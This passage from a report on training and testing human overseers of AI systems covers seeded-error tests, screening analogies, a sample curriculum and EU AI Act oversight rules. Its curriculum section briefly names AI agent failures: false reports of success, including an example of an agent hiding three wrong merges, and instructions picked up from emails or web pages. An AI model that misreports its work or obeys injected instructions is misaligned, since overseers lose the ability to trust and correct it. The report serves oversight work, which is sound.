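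So for every miss she learns about, she gets about 50 complaints that she was too cautious. She may well respond by approving more, and she won't be able to tell from daily experience whether she has gone too far. Years of this work can make her faster and more confident without making her better at finding faults.

Practice without good feedback can leave poor habits in place even when people can see their results. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations between students and ChatGPT during quizzes and found that students often had trouble changing their approach after it failed.

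Training can supply the missing feedback, because the trainer knows which cases are faulty. It can also supply it much faster. At a fault rate of 1%, an overseer has to review 5,000 actions to meet 50 faults. If 40% of the training cases are faulty, she needs only 125. (Some organisations also plant known faults in real work, which gives overseers feedback on the job.)

The Swedish mammography study suggests that people who see many faulty cases tend to object more readily. People trained on a set in which 40% of cases are faulty will therefore raise far too many false alarms when the real rate is 1%. Trainers should tell people the real rate and finish with practice at something close to it.

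Training feedback also has to be correct. If a trainer marks an unsafe action as safe because nothing went wrong that time, overseers will learn to approve such actions. Feedback also needs to explain which evidence they should have noticed. A score alone would not have helped the students who looked at the nitrogen flow and remembered it as normal.

### Spacing and refreshers

Overseers may have to use what they learned months after a course. Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007), in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, studied this with 192 people who learned to command a fleet in a naval "microworld", a computer simulation complex enough to require planning and attention to many things at once. Everyone received about ten hours of initial training, spread over one week for one group and two weeks for the other. Then nobody practised for eight weeks.

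When they returned, the group with spaced training did better on the last mission they had practised and showed no loss of skill, while the group with one week of training had lost some. However, the schedule explained only about 4% of the differences between people, and it did not affect performance on a new, harder mission or how quickly people regained their skill with further practice.

Arthur and colleagues also tested refresher videos, each about ten minutes long, that showed a poor way of handling a situation and then a good one. During the eight weeks, some participants had to come in each week to watch a video, others could watch them online if they wanted to, and the rest had no access. Watching did not help people with the familiar mission, but viewers did 0.38 standard deviations better on the new one.

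Only 22 of the 76 people with optional access watched any of the videos, despite prizes of $75 and $50 for the best scores on their return. These 22 were more confident and keener to master the task than the other 54, but not significantly more able or knowledgeable. The researchers counted the 22 as viewers and moved the other 54 into the group without refreshers, so some of the viewers' advantage may have come from their motivation rather than the videos. Comparing only the people who had to watch with those who had no access would have avoided this problem.

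The results suggest spreading overseers' training over more than one week and including refreshers in paid working time. They also suggest that overseers need different kinds of practice to remember old cases and to handle new ones. Eight weeks is probably shorter than the gap between serious failures of a good AI system, so the loss over a year could be much greater.

### A sample curriculum for overseers of AI agents

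The plan below is for people who approve or stop an AI agent's actions in a company's computer systems, with help from an automatic monitor. "Direct" evidence comes from an experiment that tested that kind of training on people checking a machine's output. None of the experiments above trained people to oversee AI agents, so even the direct evidence requires some extrapolation.

| Time | What the overseer does | Evidence |
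|---|---|---|
| Week 1, 2 hours | Learns what the agent's commands do and which data and systems matter most, then takes a test | Analogy with X-ray screeners |
| Week 1, 2 hours | Marks 20 recorded actions "approve", "ask" or "stop", then compares her reasons with agreed ones | Analogy with frame-of-reference training |
| Week 1, 2 hours | Practises reading logs and file changes, questioning the agent, pausing it and undoing its work | Partly direct, from Clerc and colleagues' pupils |
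| Week 2, two sessions of 2 hours | Reviews recorded tasks that include every known type of failure, with feedback after each decision | Direct, from students in simulated control rooms |
| Week 3, 1 hour | Estimates the chance that each of 60 actions is faulty, then sees how often she was right | Analogy with calibration training |
| Week 3, 2 hours | Reviews a long run of mostly sound actions, with faults at close to the real rate | Inference from studies of rare faults |
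| Every week, 10 minutes | Watches a recent case handled badly and then well | Analogy with the naval simulation |
| Every two months, 2 hours | Practises on newly discovered failures, partly without the monitor | Analogy; the interval is a guess |

The initial course takes 13 hours. The failure sessions in the second week should cover harmful actions, false reports of success, and instructions the agent picked up from an email or web page. They should also cover the monitor's false alarms and missed problems, because Bahner and colleagues found that experience with one kind of failure did not protect people from another.

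In one exercise, the agent's task is to merge duplicate customer records. Its summary reports 412 merges and no errors, and the monitor has flagged nothing. The log shows that the agent matched 409 of the pairs by email address and the other three by surname alone. The overseer decides whether to approve the changes and writes down the line in the log that decided it for her. The trainer waits until she has done so before showing her that the three surname matches each combined the records of two different people. Writing down the evidence is meant to stop people from opening a log without reading it carefully. No experiment described here has tested that step.

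*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, an article on treating severe infections, proposes similar exercises in which clinicians make their own assessment first, practise with deliberately wrong AI recommendations, and pause whenever the AI's advice conflicts with the patient's condition. The proposal is sensible but untested, and assessing first did not help the physicians who listened to heart sounds.

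If a company has only one day for training and its overseers already know the systems, it should keep the two failure sessions and the practice with logs and controls. It could leave out a lecture on how language models work with little loss.

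## How should overseers and their tools be tested?

An employer that has trained its overseers or bought them a new interface will want to know whether they now catch more faults. Ordinary work rarely shows this, because nobody knows how many faults the overseers missed. Testers can instead place known faults, called seeded errors, among real cases and record whether the overseer objects.

Alternatively, experts can recheck a random sample of the outputs that overseers accepted. If 1% of outputs are faulty and overseers miss a fifth of those, about 0.2% of accepted outputs are faulty. The experts would have to recheck about 25,000 outputs to find 50 missed faults, whereas a tester can plant 50 errors in a few weeks.

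### Airports, breast screening and nuclear reactors

Airports use threat image projection to test the people who watch X-ray screens. From time to time, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. It then tells the screener that the threat was fictional or, if she missed it, shows her where it was. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, presents the method in its guidance *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) as a way to keep overseers of automated systems alert.

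A screener's score is the share of projected threats that she reports during her normal shifts. In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined whether such scores are good enough to judge individuals. They recommended pooling each person's results until there are enough of them, and using a large image library that represents the threats screeners have to find, since some images are much harder than others.

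Real bombs are so rare that an airport can't check whether screeners with high projection scores catch more of them. The closest substitute is a covert test, in which an investigator tries to carry a banned object through the checkpoint. ABC News reported in 2015 that US investigators had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. They were testing the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so the result doesn't show that projection scores are wrong, only that a test at the X-ray screen leaves out much of the job.

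PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening) tests readers in the UK's breast screening programme outside their ordinary work. They judge sets of 60 difficult mammograms for which the organisers know the right answers, and can compare their results with their colleagues'. The test measures hit rates and false-alarm rates on identical cases, which makes comparisons between readers much fairer than comparisons of their daily work.

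In a 2023 study by Yan Chen and colleagues, 552 readers found 90% of the cancers in two test sets of mammograms and wrongly recalled 24% of the other cases. In ordinary UK screening, readers recall only about 4% of women, so they must use a different criterion in the test. A 2013 study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe suggests that this can change how many cancers they miss. When the researchers mixed mammograms with known results into a US hospital's normal workload, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. They missed 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer.

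A test can rank people correctly even if it overstates how many cancers they would find at work. Chen and colleagues reported in 2020 that readers who did better on the PERFORMS test also tended to do better in real screening. But David Gur and colleagues found in 2008 that nine radiologists differed more from each other in a laboratory than they had when reading the same examinations in the clinic. PERFORMS therefore seems useful for finding readers who need help, but a small gap between two readers' scores may not reflect a real difference in their work.

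The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests more of the overseer's job. Applicants for a reactor operator's licence must score at least 80% on a written examination and pass an operating test, part of which takes place in a control-room simulator. In the simulator, examiners might make an instrument fail and then start a leak. They grade how well each applicant diagnoses the problem, follows procedures, works the controls and communicates with the crew. Licensed operators take another operating test every year.

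The simulator examination tests noticing, diagnosing and intervening, while the X-ray and mammogram tests mostly cover noticing. But applicants know that something is about to go wrong, so the examination can't show how alert they would be on a quiet night. Serious accidents are also too rare to show whether people with high scores handle them better. The examination's tasks closely resemble the job, which is a reasonable argument for using it but not evidence that scores predict performance on the job.

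A company could build a similar test for people who oversee AI agents by replaying an agent's work in a copy of its computer systems. The overseer would have to find the fault, stop the agent and undo the damage.

### What a score of 40 out of 50 means

Suppose a reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeded errors. Her score is 80%, but with another 50 errors of the same kind she might have caught 36 or 44. A common formula for the 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

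[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the score, n the number of errors and z is 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the interval runs from 67% to 89%. Her true rate could be mediocre or very good.

This makes pass marks unreliable when the test is short. If the pass mark is 40 out of 50, a reviewer whose true rate is exactly 80% will fail 42% of the time, and one whose true rate is 70% will pass 8% of the time. If an employer raised the pass mark to 45, a reviewer with a true rate of 80% would pass less than 5% of the time, but one with a true rate of 90% would fail 38% of the time.

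Comparing two groups takes even more errors. To tell a rate of 80% from one of 90%, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

seeded errors, or roughly 200. A reviewer who handles 200 outputs a day, 1% of them seeded, meets two seeded errors a day, so she would need 100 working days to reach that number. It is much quicker to pool the results of many reviewers, which is usually enough for judging an interface or a course.

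Pooled results require more errors than independent results would, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each reviewer sees m errors and the correlation between her results is ρ, the required number of errors rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With 20 errors per reviewer and a modest correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 390 errors instead of 200. Recruiting more reviewers and giving each fewer errors reduces this increase.

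### Planting errors in AI work

Seeded errors measure only the hit rate. The test also needs outputs that experts have confirmed are sound, so that testers can count false alarms. If the reviewer with 40 hits also objects to 20 of 200 sound outputs, her d′ is 2.12, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 2.6. Testing can make people more willing to object, so a later rise in her hit rate shows improvement only if her d′ rises too.

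Seeding also raises the base rate of faults. If 0.5% of real outputs are faulty and testers add seeded errors to another 2%, the reviewer sees five times as many faults. She will probably catch a larger share of them, so her score will overstate how well she did before the testing began. Her higher catch rate is a benefit if the seeding is permanent, but if the employer tests for a month and then stops, the score will be a poor measure of her usual performance.

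Realistic test errors are hard to make. A person who edits a mistake into an AI's report may leave a sentence that doesn't sound like the AI, just as a gun badly projected onto an X-ray image may stick out of the side of a suitcase. Real faults from the same system avoid this problem, but the ones on file are easier to spot than average because somebody has already noticed them. An employer can get a fairer sample by having experts check a batch of outputs exhaustively, with no time limit, and then planting the faults they find in the work that overseers review.

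Tests should also reproduce normal working conditions. According to the EDPS, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories, and advisers could officially override the result. But they had heavy workloads, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Advisers might have spotted wrong categories in a test without these pressures and still accepted them at work. Testers should therefore plant errors in the overseers' normal queue, keep the normal targets, and count an error as caught only if the overseer takes the action that would have stopped it.

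Testers must also ensure that a seeded error does no harm if the overseer misses it. A projected image of a bomb is harmless, but a seeded command to delete a database could actually delete it. The software has to intercept the command after the overseer's decision or run it only on a copy of the database. Belzak and colleagues avoided this problem by attaching their fake alerts to recordings of people who had already received their results.

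Reviewers learn to recognise test items when they talk to each other, remember an odd case from last month, or notice that seeded files have a different date format. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office reported that airport screeners did worse in covert tests run by an outside contractor than in those run by airport staff. One possible reason is that screeners recognised the local testers. An employer can check whether reviewers recognise test items by mixing new errors with old ones of similar difficulty. If reviewers catch 90% of the old errors and 70% of the new ones, the lower figure is the better guide to how well they catch real errors. Tying pay to test scores gives reviewers a strong reason to share the answers.

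A high score also doesn't show how well an overseer catches errors unlike those in the test. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed in the early 1970s that programmers could estimate the bugs left in a program by seeding it with known bugs. If testers find 40 of 50 seeded bugs and 24 real ones, there should be about 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 real bugs, so six remain. The estimate assumes that real bugs are as easy to find as seeded ones. If those 24 are only 40% of the real bugs, there are 60, and 36 remain.

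Testers can seed only the kinds of fault they have thought of, but they can still measure how well overseers cope with surprises. To do this, they can keep one kind of fault, such as false reports of success, out of all training and earlier tests, then seed it without warning. Experts should also recheck a random sample of the outputs that overseers accepted. This is inefficient, but it can reveal kinds of fault that are missing from the test.

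### Finding the tighter limit in one workplace

The same material can show whether skill or the interface is limiting overseers in a particular job. A full version would use the crossed design from the first section, but the procedure below needs only a prototype of the new interface and the current staff.

1. Measure ordinary reviewers on the present tools, at normal speed.
2. Test the best reviewers on the same tools, also at normal speed. Their lead shows roughly how much better training or recruitment could achieve.
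3. Test ordinary reviewers on the prototype, after enough practice to get used to it.
4. Repeat the tests on the present tools with unlimited time, and then with unlimited time and all the evidence anyone could collect, such as complete files and logs.

The employer should use an earlier, separate test to choose the best reviewers, so that the choice doesn't depend on luck. No reviewer should see the same output twice, and each output should appear equally often under each condition.

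| Result | Likely limit |
|---|---|
| The best reviewers do much better, and the prototype adds little | Skill |
| The prototype adds a lot, and the best reviewers do little better | Interface |
| Both make a large difference | Either, so costs decide |
| Only extra time helps | Workload |
| Only full evidence helps | Information that the tools don't provide |
| Nothing helps | Disputed faults, or a task too hard for everyone tested |

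If neither the best reviewers nor the prototype does much better, the employer should also test the best reviewers on the prototype, in case the two help only together.

### Spending €150,000

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to draft decisions on 400,000 claims a year, and 2% of the drafts (8,000) are faulty. Eighty reviewers check the drafts on a screen that also shows the AI's summary of each claim. A prototype interface puts the relevant policy clause and the customer's documents next to each statement in the draft. The insurer has €150,000 to spend on better oversight.

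It tests 20 ordinary reviewers and its eight best. Each condition includes 200 judgements of faulty drafts and 200 of sound ones. The figures are invented, and the false-alarm rate is 5% throughout.

| Condition | Ordinary reviewers: faults caught | Best reviewers: faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Present tools, normal time | 55% | 62% |
| Prototype, normal time | 76% | Not tested |
| Present tools, unlimited time | 59% | 66% |
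| Unlimited time and full evidence | 80% | 92% |

Ordinary reviewers on the prototype beat the best reviewers on the present tools by 14 points. If we assume, as before, a correlation of 0.05 between one person's answers, the 95% interval for this difference is about 2 to 26 points. Unlimited time adds only four points for either group, and providing full evidence as well adds a further 21 and 26 points. The reviewers miss faults mostly because the evidence isn't on their screens.

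This comparison works only because the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%. If it had risen to 14% on the prototype, d′ would have been about 1.8 on both screens.

A full course for all 80 reviewers would cost €60,000, including their time. The new interface would cost €140,000, so the insurer can't afford both. The table treats all 80 as ordinary reviewers for simplicity.

| Option | Extra faults caught in a year | Cost per extra fault |
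|---|---|---|
| Course that makes everyone as good as the best | 560 | €107 |
| Course that closes half the gap | 280 | €214 |
| New interface | 1,680 | €83 |

The insurer should buy the interface if a missed fault costs it and its customers more than about €83 on average. Hiring two more reviewers would use most of the budget to give everyone 2.5% more time, and even unlimited time would catch only 320 more faults. The €10,000 left after buying the interface would cover about two hours of practice for each reviewer on faults that the interface doesn't reveal.

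The insurer should run the test again after the change. With full evidence, the best reviewers led the others by 12 points instead of seven. Skill will therefore probably matter more once the evidence is on the screen, and the insurer may do better to spend next year's money on the course.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU amended the AI Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law postponed the rules for high-risk systems and rewrote the article on AI literacy, but did not change the wording of the two articles on human oversight. The dates below come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

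| Article | Who has to act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Developers and deployers of AI systems | 2 February 2025; present wording from 27 July 2026 |
| 14, design for oversight | Developers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| 26, choice of overseers | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates as Article 14 |

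The earlier date covers listed uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and the later one covers AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Articles 14 and 26 are therefore law, but as of December 2026 no company has to comply with them yet.

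Article 14 is mainly about the interface and other tools. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the amended Act, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system safely, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

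None of these requirements sets a numerical threshold. A developer could claim to have dealt with automation bias by putting a warning on the screen, although raters in the Google experiment deferred to wrong verdicts despite such warnings. A seeded-error test would show whether the warning worked, but Article 14 doesn't require one.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It doesn't define "necessary", and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. Deployers must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. Testers could use real faults from those logs, subject to data protection law.

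In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (2026), Victoria McClune complains that nobody says how companies should meet or enforce this requirement. She overstates the enforcement problem, since the Act lets authorities fine deployers who break Article 26. But an authority would struggle to prove an overseer incompetent without an agreed way to measure competence.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act has become weaker. It used to require developers and deployers to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, in the words of the European Commission's *AI talent skills and literacy*. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and the Parliament and Council added that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The stated reasons are that the old duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies.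 The change probably does little harm to oversight, because general AI literacy poorly predicts whether people catch AI errors. Article 26 still requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be competent.

A performance test could still arrive through technical standards. If a developer follows one of the EU's harmonised standards, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. The European Commission must also write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these guidelines could recommend a test without making it compulsory.

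### The EDPS guidance and the Dagstuhl framework

The EDPS guidance is more practical than the Act, though it is not legally binding and doesn't interpret the law. It recommends that training include examples of the system's failures. It also recommends that outside auditors examine how much overseers depend on the system, whether the interface supports them and whether they have enough time. Finally, it suggests "awareness checkpoints", such as simulated anomalies, which would keep overseers alert and produce data on their attention.

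The EDPS doesn't say how many anomalies to use, how to count false alarms or what score is good enough. In one of its examples, auditors of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation 95% of the time. The EDPS treats this as a reason to question whether the officers were judging independently. But as with approvals of an AI agent's commands, a high rate could also mean that the system is usually right. Testing officers on realistic training cases, some with wrong risk scores, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

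The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues is better for working out who should do what. It separates real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Organisations fill in a template that records the signals overseers receive, how they decide and what they can do. When the researchers tried it on a hiring system, they found that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other.

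A completed template shows that an arrangement makes sense on paper, but not that the overseers catch faults. Gaube and colleagues list how to evaluate effectiveness among the open questions, though they do judge oversight by how much harm it prevents, which is a stricter standard than the Act's list of abilities. Seeded errors fit into their systemic layer, because the results mean little until they have accumulated for weeks.

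Neither the Act, the EDPS nor the Dagstuhl framework sets a performance test with a pass mark. A single mark for all high-risk systems would make little sense, because an organisation could meet it by planting easier errors in its test. Regulators could instead require deployers to publish their overseers' hit and false-alarm rates, along with a sample of retired test items so that outsiders could judge the difficulty. The Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to publish these rates for their human moderators.
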